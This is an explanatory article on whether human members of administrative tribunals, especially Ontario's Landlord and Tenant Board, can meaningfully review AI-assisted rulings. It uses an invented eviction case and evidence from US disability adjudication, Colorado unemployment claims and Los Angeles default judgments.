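# AI-Assisted Rulings in Administrative Tribunals and Whether Human Members Can Meaningfully Review Them

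## What tribunals decide, and what fairness requires of them

An administrative tribunal is a body outside the ordinary courts that a statute empowers to decide a particular kind of dispute, such as an eviction, a refused benefit or an immigration claim. Its members, whom some tribunals call adjudicators, arbitrators or tribunal judges, decide the cases. Members have long had help from clerks, lawyers and colleagues, and some can now also use large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text in response to a request. Such a system can summarise a case file, draft a ruling or suggest who should win. A ruling that a member issues after such help is an AI-assisted ruling. Whether it is still the member's own depends on what the member did with the help, and the law on that question starts from duties that long predate the software.

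### Tribunals, courts and government offices

Tribunals Ontario, in Canada, is made up of 12 tribunals that together apply more than 50 statutes, on subjects including property assessment, parole, discrimination and rented homes. Ontario's *Statutory Powers Procedure Act* (1990), which sets a common procedure for such bodies, defines a tribunal as "one or more persons" given the power by statute to decide someone's legal rights, or their eligibility for a benefit or a licence.

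A tribunal can decide only what its statute assigns to it, while a court can hear many kinds of claim. Tribunal procedure is also looser, which suits people who have no lawyer and rely on everyday documents such as receipts. Under the Statutory Powers Procedure Act, a tribunal may act on unsworn testimony and on documents that a court would refuse to admit, provided they are relevant and no privilege or statute excludes them.

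Some tribunals review decisions made by government offices. In Ontario, an applicant who is refused social assistance can appeal to the Social Benefits Tribunal, which is separate from the office that refused. The Landlord and Tenant Board, by contrast, mostly settles disputes between private parties, and in an ordinary eviction case the member makes the first decision.

Ontario's cabinet appoints the Board's members, and one member can hear a case alone. In December 2025 Tribunals Ontario had 385 adjudicators across all its tribunals, 221 of them part-time. Recruitment has been difficult. An adjudicator's starting pay fell from 81% of a justice of the peace's in 2018 to 64% in 2025, before the province announced a 16.5% increase. Tribunals Ontario's *Guidelines for Reasons Review and Decision Quality Standards* acknowledge that some members join without legal training. The person who must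 catch a legal mistake in a draft may therefore not be a lawyer.

### An eviction case

The Landlord and Tenant Board holds most of the hearings in this group. It held over 74,000 of about 101,000 in 2023–24, according to Kathy Laird, a retired human rights lawyer and member of the campaign group Tribunal Watch Ontario. *Under the Ford government* (Laird, 2025) reports that well over 80% of applications to the Board are for eviction and that more than 90% of tenants there have no lawyer. The article is an opinion piece by a critic of the Board's leadership, though much of it draws on official data.

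The volume has since grown. Tribunals Ontario reported that the Board scheduled over 111,000 hearings in 2025 and, as of 12 December, was on track to resolve over 106,000 cases that year, both records. More than half of the applications were about unpaid rent. Nearly all hearings take place by video or telephone. Tribunals Ontario's *Landlord and Tenant Board Key Performance Indicators* list 22 in-person hearings among some 46,000 held in English between April and September 2025. The Board aims to issue decisions within 20 days of the last hearing in rent cases and within 35 days in most others. It met those targets in 83% to 89% of cases in the last nine months of 2025.

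Tribunals Ontario's *If You Are Locked out of Your Unit* describes five steps in most evictions. The landlord gives the tenant a notice to end the tenancy. If the tenant stays, the landlord applies to the Board, and the Board schedules a hearing. A member then issues a written order, which may let the tenant stay or may set a date for leaving. If the tenant is still there after that date, the landlord can take the order to the sheriff, the only person who may enforce it. An eviction order binds every occupant of the home, including people who took no part in the hearing.

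Tenants who owe rent can still void the eviction order if they pay everything owed by the enforcement date, as the tenants' legal clinic ACTO explains in *Eviction Order and Sheriff process*, but those who cannot pay lose their homes.

An arrears case is partly arithmetic, but the Government of Ontario's *Residential Tenancies Act, 2006* also requires a member who holds a hearing to review the circumstances and consider refusing or postponing the eviction, even if the tenant clearly owes the money. The member must refuse if the landlord is in serious breach of the landlord's responsibilities, or is applying because the tenant tried to enforce a legal right. The member cannot tell from a rent ledger whether a broken furnace is a serious breach, or whether a family with a sick child should have another two months.

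Delay also does harm, and in a rent case most of it falls on the landlord. In early 2023, an application over unpaid rent took eight to ten months to reach a hearing. By December 2025, Tribunals Ontario had cut that to nine weeks. At a rent of $2,000 a month, the longer wait adds $16,000 to $20,000 to the debt and the shorter one about $4,000. The Board can order the tenant to pay, up to $50,000 since October 2025, but an order is worth little against someone who has no money. Tenants with their own complaints also wait, an average of 277 days in 2024 compared with 40 in 2018, according to Laird.

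It is disputed how much of the recent improvement is due to the Board's own measures. Tribunals Ontario credits new staff, technology and scheduling, but in Law Times' *Watchdog says Tribunals Ontario's annual report relies on unusual figures*, a watchdog group argued that the data in an earlier annual report did not support a similar claim. By the Board's own count, only about half of its cases finish within 90 days, against a target of 80%. Such delays give a tribunal an obvious reason to want faster drafting, but for now Tribunals Ontario bars its adjudicators, including the Board's members, from using AI tools.

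### The duties behind a ruling

Procedural fairness, the oldest of the duties, legally requires that those affected be able to know and answer the case before an impartial decision-maker. If a landlord claims five months' rent, the tenant must be able to find out which months and produce the receipts. The Residential Tenancies Act requires the Board to use the quickest method that still gives everyone directly affected an adequate opportunity to "know the issues and be heard". The Statutory Powers Procedure Act adds reasonable notice of the hearing and the right to call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's.

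These rights have limits. If a tenant has had notice and does not attend, the member may go ahead without them. The Board can also order an eviction without a hearing in a few situations, such as when the tenant had agreed in writing to leave. Once a provision that Ontario passed in November 2025 is in force, a tenant will have to pay half of the claimed arrears before raising complaints against the landlord at an arrears hearing.

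The decision-maker must also be impartial and independent. A member who owns a flat in the landlord's building should not decide whether the landlord may evict the neighbours, and members of the Board must declare any interest in residential rental property. Independence also means freedom from pressure inside the tribunal, so a manager may not tell a member to evict more quickly or more often. Members have less of this protection than judges because they serve for fixed terms and, under the Tribunals Ontario guidelines, might not be recommended for reappointment if they fall short of the quality standards.

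The member who hears a case must decide it. If a tenant describes a winter without heating, the member who heard that testimony must decide whether to believe it. To preserve this link, Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act extends a Board member's term by four weeks if it expires between the hearing and the ruling, solely so that the member can finish the decision. However, since July 2025 the chair of an Ontario tribunal has been able to reassign a case when the member falls ill or takes unreasonably long.

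A closely related rule bans delegation, which means handing a decision to someone, or something, that the law has not appointed to make it. A member may ask a clerk to add up the missed payments, but may not let the clerk choose which tenants to evict and then sign the results. The legislature can authorize more people to decide. In Ontario, it took an express statutory provision to let the Board designate employees as "hearing officers", who can hold hearings and make orders where the respondent fails to appear and in other cases that the Board's rules specify.

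Tribunals first had to distinguish delegation from taking advice when the helpers were human. Under the guidelines, a member may send draft reasons to a colleague or a staff lawyer for comment. Outside training periods this is voluntary. The member may accept or reject any suggestion, and the reviewer must not use the process to steer the result. If the comments raise an issue or a legal authority that nobody mentioned at the hearing, the member should consider whether fairness requires going back to the parties. A member can also take a draft to a meeting of the tribunal's members, within limits that the Supreme Court of Canada set in 1990 in *IWA v. Consolidated-Bathurst Packaging*. But the member assigned to the case must make the decision. These rules assume that the member has reached a view before getting help, since the reviewer comments on a draft that the member wrote. A language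 model can produce the draft before the member has formed any view, and the guidelines, last amended in May 2022, were not written for that order of events.

The last duty is to give reasons, the written explanation that parties and courts use to judge whether a ruling was properly made. A tenant who testified that the landlord had agreed to late payment should be able to read why the member did not accept that testimony. Ontario's Statutory Powers Procedure Act requires a tribunal to put its final decision in writing, but it requires written reasons only if a party asks for them. According to *The Order and Beyond*, a chapter on the Board's orders, arrears orders contain a calculation of what the tenant owes, and the Board usually adds reasons in other kinds of cases. A party who receives no reasons has 30 days to request them.

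Reasons matter a lot because outsiders can see so little else. Under the rule of deliberative secrecy, nobody can normally question decision-makers about how they reached a decision. The guidelines extend this secrecy to a member's notes and drafts, and the Residential Tenancies Act protects Board members from having to testify in civil proceedings about what they learned on the job. Finished orders are becoming easier to find because the Board began posting them as open data in July 2026, as Tribunals Ontario's *Increasing Public Access to Final LTB Orders* (2026) announced.

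### What a court can correct

A party who thinks the Board's order is wrong can first ask the Board to review it. Since 1 July 2026, the deadline for asking has been 15 days instead of 30, according to Tribunals Ontario's *Legislative Changes at the Landlord and Tenant Board* (2026). A member reads the request and may deny it without a hearing, and the sheriff can then go ahead with the eviction, according to *Ask the Board to review the order* from the legal information site Steps to Justice.

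A party can take a Board decision to the Divisional Court, a branch of Ontario's Superior Court, in two ways. One is an appeal, which can raise only questions of law, such as whether the member applied the right test for a serious breach. An appeal cannot reopen a question of fact, such as whether the tenant paid the March rent. In *Lafontaine v. Grant* (2019), excerpted in Riverview Legal Services' *Right of Appeal (LTB)*, a man disputed the Board's finding that he had his own kitchen and bathroom in the basement. The Divisional Court dismissed his appeal because he was arguing about facts.

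The other route is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, fair and reasonable. Ontario Courts' *Guide to Appeals in Divisional Court* confirms that judicial review remains available for questions of fact, and mixed questions of fact and law, that cannot be appealed. The judges can set aside a ruling by a biased member, or one that no reasonable reading of the evidence supports. They do not rehear the case or ask whether they would have evicted the tenant themselves, and they usually leave in place a finding that is mistaken but defensible.

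Parties can challenge a ruling for insufficient reasons, because a failure to give sufficient reasons is itself an error of law, as the court held in *McAvany v. Kingston Home Base* (2025), quoted in Caselaw.Ninja's *Judgement (Sufficient Reasons)* (2025). This protects parties more against a ruling that explains nothing than against a fluent ruling that explains the wrong facts, and language models are good at producing fluent text.

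Few parties reach a court, and the procedure largely explains why. Ontario Courts' *The Steps in a Divisional Court Appeal Case* lists what an appellant has to prepare: a written argument of up to 40 pages, a book of exhibits, a compendium of documents and usually a transcript of the hearing, at the appellant's own expense. The court admits new evidence only in exceptional circumstances. Tenants have one advantage, because appealing an eviction order automatically suspends it. That can keep a family housed for months and leave a landlord unpaid for as long. In the Divisional Court's *Stewart v. Emerald Limited Partnership* (2025), a tenant without a lawyer challenged an eviction for unpaid rent. The court opened the file in 2024, heard the appeal in March 2025 and ruled that September.

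Courts are therefore poorly placed to correct the most likely kind of mistake in an AI-assisted ruling. Suppose a summary of the file leaves out two rent payments and the member relies on it. The error is one of fact, the tenant probably has no lawyer, and the only sign of the mistake in the order may be a wrong total. Unless the tenant notices and persuades the Board to review its order within days, nobody will check the file again after the member.

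### Three roles for a machine

How much that check has to cover depends on what the machine did. A machine assists when it handles material for a member who works out the result alone, for example by putting the documents in date order, transcribing the hearing or tidying the grammar of a finished draft. It recommends when it proposes a result, such as granting the eviction but postponing it for 30 days. It decides when its output takes effect without a person having considered the individual case. The outcome is then an automated decision, such as an order that a computer issues as soon as a tenant misses an instalment.

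Assisting is hard to separate from recommending in practice. Even a clerical-sounding request to "draft the order" produces a recommendation, whether or not anyone asked for one, because a draft has to state a result. A summary can also favor one side, for example by giving a page to the missed payments and only a line to the broken furnace. Recommending can in turn become deciding if members sign whatever they receive.

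In law, a ruling belongs to the member who signs it, but it is difficult to say when signing an AI-assisted ruling amounts to deciding the case. A reasonable starting point is to require meaningful review, in which the member has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. A member who goes through the rent ledger and the tenant's photographs before adopting a draft would meet this standard, but one who signs forty drafts in an afternoon almost certainly would not. The tenants would receive orders that look the same in either case.

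## Where AI tools enter a tribunal case

In an invented eviction case, the tribunal follows Ontario's rules but lets its members use AI. The rent is $1,800 a month. On 2 April the landlord applies to evict a tenant who has paid nothing since the start of January and owes $7,200. Rent for May and June falls due before the hearing on 8 June, and the tenant makes one payment of $1,800 on 4 June, so she owes $9,000 at the hearing.

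The tenant has no lawyer. She has uploaded 40 pages of photographs and text messages, some of the messages in Portuguese, about the building's furnace. It broke down in January, and the landlord still has not repaired it. A serious breach by the landlord rules out an eviction, so the furnace could decide the case. With the landlord's documents, the file is 90 pages long.

### From the application to the hearing

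Form-reading software extracts names, dates, the amount claimed and other entries for the tribunal's database from the landlord's application, which is usually a PDF or a scan. On a poor scan it may read $7,200 as $1,200. This is one of the safer uses as long as a clerk still looks at the form, because the clerk will see the mistake.

British Columbia's court services branch is testing a tool that extracts text from responses to civil claims, according to the Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, a survey current to February 2026. If the extracted text meets an accuracy threshold, the tool files the form automatically. Otherwise, it marks the doubtful parts for a person to check. The branch expects to need the tool less as more people complete their forms online.

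At the hearing, transcription software turns the recording into text, and a small error can matter. If the tenant says "I didn't agree to move out" and the software transcribes "didn't" as "did", the transcript contains a concession she never made. The member who was there may remember what she said, but a judge on appeal has only the transcript and perhaps the recording.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, records and transcribes its hearings with HeaRT, a system that uses generative AI. The agency was due to finish installing HeaRT nationwide in March 2025. Its announcement, *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025), puts the number of people affected at about 500,000 a year and the savings at about $5 million. It describes the transcripts as more accurate but gives no error rate.

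Canadian courts have had mixed results with transcription tools. Prince Edward Island's court staff tried one and found its output too poor to use even as a rough transcript. British Columbia's preliminary tests went quite well, and poor audio caused more trouble than accents did. Audio could also be a problem for Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board, which holds most of its hearings remotely.

Translation software would turn the tenant's Portuguese messages into English. The word *aquecedor* can mean a fixed heating unit or a portable heater. If the translation reads "my heater is broken", the landlord's failure could look like a fault in the tenant's own appliance, and a member who doesn't read Portuguese cannot notice the ambiguity.

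Canada's Courts Administration Service, which supports the federal courts, spent six months comparing three translation tools on 62 decisions in 13 areas of law. It now uses one of them, and legal translators review the output sentence by sentence. The Administrative Tribunals Support Service of Canada, which serves 12 federal tribunals and two territorial labour boards, has run a similar pilot in which legal editors work from a machine's first draft. A tribunal that translated evidence by machine would need the same kind of specialist to review the text before the member relied on it.

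### Summarising the file

A summarising tool condenses the whole file into a page or so of claims, dates and evidence. It can get details wrong or leave them out.

Longer case files make such a tool more tempting. A US disability claimant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force of benefits and technology experts. About 80% of the records have no fixed structure, and a study cited in the report estimated that half of the evidence repeats earlier visits. In July 2024 more than 1.2 million initial claims were waiting for a decision.

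The Social Security Administration's tool for these files, IMAGEN, works more like a search engine than a summariser. It converts medical records into machine-readable text and helps an examiner find particular diagnoses, reports and laboratory results. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes it as combining language processing with predictive analytics. A 2021 newsletter quoted in the blog post *IMAGEN How Skeptical I Am* (2021) adds that IMAGEN recognises synonyms and abbreviations. It can also suggest "listings", which are impairments that the agency accepts as disabling if they are severe enough. Seventeen states had it at that time.

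Some of the state examiners who make the initial decision and the first reconsideration use IMAGEN, so it enters the process before a claim reaches a hearing. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* records an investment of nearly $2 million, begun in October 2024, to improve IMAGEN and the agency's case processing system. The fund expects the investment to improve accuracy and save thousands of work hours, but these are not measured results.

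A search tool depends on the user knowing what to look for. An examiner who searches a file for a back injury may never open the one letter from a psychiatrist, and a suggested listing can narrow attention in the same way. But the examiner still reads the original pages that the search returns, whereas a member who reads only a summary of the eviction file sees none of the tenant's photographs.

### Legal research and drafting

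A legal research tool takes a question, such as when a broken furnace counts as a serious breach, and returns statutes and earlier rulings. Some of these may be outdated or irrelevant, and if a language model writes the answer, the answer may cite a ruling that does not exist.

The Administrative Tribunals Support Service tested a research tool with its own lawyers, who advise tribunals but do not decide cases. It judged the pilot a success and expanded it. Each tribunal must choose for itself whether its members use AI.

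The Superior Court of Québec, a court rather than a tribunal, began testing chatbots with volunteer judges in fall 2025. It tests each phase with at least two groups so that it can compare their experiences. The chatbots support legal research, drafting and translation, and they draw on a fixed pool of reliable legal sources. To avoid false content, the court limited their ability to summarise. They also refuse any request to make a decision or write a judicial text. The court introduced them partly because judges could already use free tools not designed for legal work. Judges can still turn to those tools when the court's chatbots refuse a request, so the court is relying on its judges to prefer the safer option.

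Suppose that the tribunal in the example has a tool without this restriction, and the member asks it to draft an order for unpaid rent. Many such tools begin by searching the file. The software cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred words. A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It does the same with the member's request. The software scores each passage *p* against the request *q*, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

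similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A score near 1 means the passage and the request are about much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software gives a language model the request, the ten or twenty best-scoring passages, and a template for an order.

The model writes the order one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable every next token is, given the passages, the template and the text so far, and the software picks one of the more probable ones. If one of the passages is a ledger that ends in "$9,000", that figure becomes a probable continuation of "the tenant owes". The passages make correct statements more likely, but nothing in this procedure compares the finished sentences with the file, so a developer has to add that check.

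Current models can process a 90-page file whole, so a tool may skip the search for relevant pages. The model then has every page available when it drafts, but it still has to select what goes into a two-page order.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides various civil disputes online, sent representatives to demonstrations of tightly controlled generative AI. They saw it give wrong answers even when it had only correct information to work from. The tribunal concluded that its members and staff would have to double-check everything, and that this work would outweigh any savings from the tool. The Action Committee survey does not name the tools or count the errors, so it is hard to tell whether newer models would change that conclusion.

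In the United States, the Social Security Administration has told the National Academy of Social Insurance task force that it might use generative AI in the future to help write disability determinations.

### Three errors in one order

In the example, the tool drafts a ruling that evicts the tenant and orders her to pay $10,800. The draft is well organised but contains three errors.

The AI-generated text cites an earlier ruling that does not exist, with a plausible name and file number, as authority for a rule that tenants cannot rely on disrepair unless they complained by registered letter. This is a hallucination, false content that a language model presents as fact. Case citations follow a regular pattern, which a model can complete without a real case behind it. The member can find the error by looking up the file number in a legal database.

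The arrears figure is also wrong. The landlord's ledger shows a balance of $10,800 on 1 June and $9,000 after the payment on 4 June, but the draft uses the earlier balance. The member can catch this by reading to the end of the ledger, or by multiplying $1,800 by six months and subtracting one payment. If nobody catches the error, the tenant will have to pay $1,800 more than she owes to void the eviction.

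Finally, the draft omits the furnace. The request was about unpaid rent, so the search ranked the ledger and the landlord's notice highest. One of the tenant's messages reads "it's 12 degrees in here again and the baby is coughing", which mentions neither rent nor repairs, and her photographs contain no text for the search to match. Where the draft should have discussed the furnace, it has a stock sentence stating that the member has considered all the circumstances and found no reason to refuse or postpone the eviction.

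The omission of the furnace is the hardest of these errors to see because the draft contains nothing to check. The member can check a citation or a dollar figure against a single source. To find missing evidence, the member has to read the 90 pages and consider what the order should have mentioned, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Linking each sentence to its source would not help much, since a draft can leave out the furnace and still have a correct source for every fact it states.

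The hearing offers some protection, because a member who heard the tenant describe a freezing flat may notice that the draft ignores it. But a tenant without a lawyer may assume the hearing is only about rent and never mention the broken furnace. The member may also write the order days later, after hearing many similar cases. If the member signs the draft unchanged, the tenant may lose her home even though the broken furnace gave her a defence.

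### Checking a finished draft

A checking tool lists possible mistakes in a draft that a person has written. The best-documented example is Insight, which the Social Security Administration uses on disability decisions. At the hearing stage, a judge usually gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision for the judge to review. The writer can run Insight on the draft before the judge issues the decision. Staff at the next level of appeal use it on decisions that judges have already issued.

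Disability decisions suit automatic checking because they all follow the same five steps:

1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work?
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment?
3. Is the impairment on the agency's list, or equal in severity to one that is?
4. Can the claimant still do a previous job?
5. Can the claimant do any other work?

The agency's templates put these findings in a fixed order, so software can easily find them. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) explains that Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the text and adds data the agency already holds, such as the claimant's date of birth. It then uses fixed rules and machine learning to check for about 30 kinds of problem. One check compares the claimant's actual age with an age-related regulation cited in the draft. Others look for breaches of agency policy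 or for contradictions, such as a finding that a claimant cannot lift heavy objects and a conclusion that the same claimant can return to a job loading trucks.

Insight shows each possible problem with links to the relevant policy. It does not decide any part of the case or recommend a remedy, and the interface reminds staff to treat its alerts as a starting point for their own analysis. The Social Security Administration (2024) says the alerts let staff fix problems before a case moves to another employee or to the claimant.

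Most of what is known about Insight's effect comes from *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*, a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals level, where analysts review judges' decisions and recommend what to do with them. Analysts who used Insight recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Senior staff sent back 12.6% of the users' cases for more work and 21.5% of the non-users'. Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case.

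These figures are encouraging, but they do not show that Insight caused the difference. Analysts chose whether to use Insight, and did so 55% to 60% of the time. More careful analysts may have been more willing to try it, or analysts may have used it on easier cases. A second internal study examined two of the alerts and found that each was right more than 86% of the time. This measures how often the alerts were false alarms, but not how many errors Insight missed.

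Less is known about the hearing level, where staff use Insight on drafts and the work is most like a tribunal member's. The agency required decision writers to use Insight for decisions wholly in the claimant's favor, but did not compare drafts written with and without it. The auditors therefore could not determine whether it had improved the drafts or reduced how many cases the appeals level sent back.

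The auditors also surveyed staff, and 302 of 633 replied. Of the 274 who had used Insight, 203 found its alerts useful and 55 did not find them accurate. At the hearing level, only 7 of 70 users said Insight made them faster, while 16 said it slowed them down. One user explained that most of the feedback arrives after the draft is complete, so acting on it means rewriting. Three years after the audit, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited.

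In the eviction case, a checker like Insight could compare the $10,800 with the ledger and search for the cited ruling in a database, but it would probably miss the furnace. Insight works from the text of the decision and the agency's case data, and does not read the medical evidence as a judge would. Requiring every order to address whether to refuse the eviction would not help either, because the stock sentence meets that requirement. A newer language model could read the whole file and list the evidence that a draft omits. This may be a better use of AI than drafting, since the member would already have reached a view and an incomplete list would do less harm than an incomplete order.

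### Recommending an outcome

A tool that recommends an outcome takes in facts about a case and returns a predicted or proposed result. The Social Security Administration's appeals office built one to estimate which pending claims were likely to succeed. It used a method called naive Bayes, which treats each characteristic of a case as a separate clue and multiplies the clues together:

P(award | characteristics) ∝ P(award) × P(characteristic 1 | award) × P(characteristic 2 | award) × …

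The office calculates one product for an award and another for a refusal, then compares the two. The clues came only from data in the case management systems, such as codes and categories, and not from the medical evidence. The model predicted too many awards. It identified about 10% of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate of fully favorable decisions was 2.5% to 3%.

The office did not show the predictions to the people deciding the cases, to avoid prejudicing them. It used the predictions only to move likely awards forward in the queue. When a prediction was wrong, a claimant with a weak case got an answer early and others waited longer.

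The same prediction would be more dangerous if it were shown to a tribunal member. Suppose 90% of past cases about unpaid rent ended in an eviction order. A tool that always recommended eviction would have a respectable accuracy of 90%, but it would be wrong about every tenant with a good defence, including the one with the broken furnace.

Some projects do put AI's conclusions in front of the decision-maker. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of AI help with fact-finding, and the American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review.

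### AI-written text from the parties

AI-written text can also reach a ruling when the member uses no AI. Suppose the landlord's agent asks a chatbot for a written argument and uploads it. The argument cites the invented ruling, gives the arrears as $10,800 and leaves out the furnace. The member, short of time, copies two paragraphs into the order. All three errors are now in the ruling, and a ban on members' use of AI would not have kept them out. A tribunal's own drafting tool could also copy from the argument, since its search is likely to rank text written in the style of a ruling highly.

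The other side can sometimes catch such errors, but only if it sees the material. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports on five appeals in which the United Kingdom's Upper Tribunal gave guidance on suspected fraud. The judges had seen realistic bank statements, residence cards and birth certificates that turned out not to be genuine. Appellants often produced their evidence at the last minute, and lower-tribunal judges often allowed the appeals without knowing that the government had never received the evidence. The Upper Tribunal warned that AI's ability to generate documents could threaten the integrity of the whole appeal system. It added that suspected AI use is not in itself a sign of fraud and that proper use of AI can help people without lawyers.

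Lawyers also file AI-written text. In a separate Upper Tribunal case that Rose describes, two people at a London law firm reported themselves to their regulator for using AI to generate the grounds of appeal and the outline of the argument. The tribunal blamed the resulting irregularities more on the solicitors' misuse of AI than on AI itself.

Evidence from third parties can carry the same risk. In 2026 the US National Academies held a workshop on AI systems that create or edit medical records, and how they might affect the information that reaches the Social Security Administration. If a doctor's software adds a symptom that the patient never mentioned, IMAGEN will find it as readily as one the patient reported.

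Tribunals are likely to receive more AI-written material in rental cases because AI makes filing easier. In England, a tenant can pay £47 to have a tribunal determine the rent after a proposed increase. Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government’s flagship rent policy won’t survive contact with AI*, argues that AI agents will soon search a tenant's messages for evidence and complete almost all the paperwork. The blog post estimates that only about 0.1% of tenants now challenge an increase, so even a small rise in that share could overwhelm the tribunal. The estimate is rough and came from a chatbot, but tenants do have an incentive to file because they do not pay the increase while they wait. Some of the new cases would come from tenants with good claims who had found the process too daunting. The new cases would also leave members with more text to read and less time for each file.

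### Use at landlord-tenant tribunals

None of the bodies that decide rental disputes in Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, New South Wales, New Zealand or England has publicly said that it lets AI draft its rulings. Ontario explicitly bans adjudicators from using AI tools. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal refuses to use generative AI in its legal work, but this isn't direct evidence about the province's tenancy cases, because a separate body, the Residential Tenancy Branch, decides most of them. In England, where courts rather than tribunals decide most evictions, the government announced in September 2026 that the Valuation Office would take over rent determinations from the tribunal to give tenants and landlords faster answers.

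Public statements cannot establish how individual members use AI. Office software now often comes with AI features already switched on. The Civil Resolution Tribunal lets staff try them only for administrative tasks, with a supervisor's approval and a report on the results. A member of another tribunal could paste a case file into a chatbot at home without having to mention it in the order.

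## What happened when adjudicators were given AI help

No published experiment appears to have tested AI help at a landlord-tenant tribunal. The nearest equivalent is a randomised trial at the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, whose adjudicators decide claims for unemployment benefits. Like tribunal members in eviction cases, they often have to choose between two accounts of the same event, a worker's and an employer's. But they work from written answers, and a hearing takes place only if someone appeals.

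### Unemployment claims in Colorado

To qualify for benefits, a claimant must have earned enough and left the job through no fault of their own. If a worker says she quit because the night shift was dangerously understaffed, and the employer says she stopped coming, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. This can take weeks. If the questions don't cover the relevant facts, the adjudicator has to send more or decide without knowing what happened.

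Magesh and colleagues built a tool that helps write these questions. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about. The adjudicator chooses among them and can add instructions. A second model then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Both models are versions of Llama-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers trained the drafting model further on 46,000 examples based on the work of Colorado's most experienced adjudicators. They did not use a larger commercial model because the claims data had to stay on the department's own systems.

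Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They alternated between a week with the tool and a week without it, and were randomly assigned which came first. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the department had originally sent, or questions the AI had written with no human editing.

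All eight adjudicators rated the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly. However, it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but in complicated ones the adjudicators spent the time they saved editing the draft. The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions. In 750 comparisons, the reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

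The adjudicators left the tool's first draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. This is encouraging for human review, but the editing used up the time that the tool was supposed to save.

The trial was small, and the department did not choose the eight adjudicators at random. A newer model would probably write better questions that need less editing. The trial measured only the questions. The claims were old, so nobody answered the new questions or decided the claims again, and the results cannot show whether AI help leads to more correct decisions.

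### Why a before-and-after comparison would have misled the department

If the department had given everyone the tool, with no control group, and compared the new questions with the old ones, it would probably have concluded that the tool worked. In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to those the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. This result is only suggestive because there were just 90 comparisons, but together with eight satisfied users it would have made a persuasive case for buying the tool.

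But adjudicators who worked without AI during the trial also did better than past practice, and by a wider margin, so something other than the AI had improved the work. The reviewers preferred these adjudicators' questions in 56% of comparisons and the original ones in 26%.

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog to clear, and the trial's software put the relevant details in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were part of a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but all of them could apply to a pilot at a tribunal, where keen members typically volunteer and managers watch the results closely. A before-and-after comparison adds everything together:

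change from past practice = effect of the tool + effect of everything else that changed

In Colorado, the first term was close to zero on average and the second was large. The two could be distinguished only because some adjudicators worked without the tool.

Magesh and colleagues still think the tool could help an office with a backlog and many new staff, because the model seems to perform about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, and the reviewers favored questions by unaided adjudicators over the model's own.

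The project has since won a national award. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the awarding organisation valued the team's commitment to evidence and evaluation. RegLab (2026), the Stanford research group that ran the trial, quotes a funder who calls the pilot "a model for other states". The evaluation deserves that praise, but a state that bought the tool because of the award would be overlooking what the evaluation found.

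### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

AI help did improve accuracy in a task with clearer right answers. When someone sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment for the claimant. It should first check that the paperwork supports the claim, because nobody else will. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. Its staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

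*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that checks the requirements one at a time. The tool first searches the file for relevant pages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then copies out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement, and the software confirms that they appear in the file. After that check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages it relied on. This guards against invented evidence, but the model can still miss a page that matters.

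The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the tool. The students had up to ten minutes per case. Three research assistants had independently reviewed every file, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. Students with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. The tool helped most where students had to search many pages for one fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

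The results are less clear for the rare cases that matter most. Only 11 of the reviewed cases had a defect that should have prevented any judgment. The published rates imply that students caught eight of them without the tool and nine with it. The tool made a bigger difference in the 18 cases where the claimant had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, with students catching 11 without it and 17 with it. Students using the tool noticed most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students avoided.

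In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had granted all six. Law students working without AI, given a checklist and ten minutes per case, rejected most of the cases with such defects. As in Colorado, a comparison with past practice would have credited the AI with gains that came partly from better working conditions.

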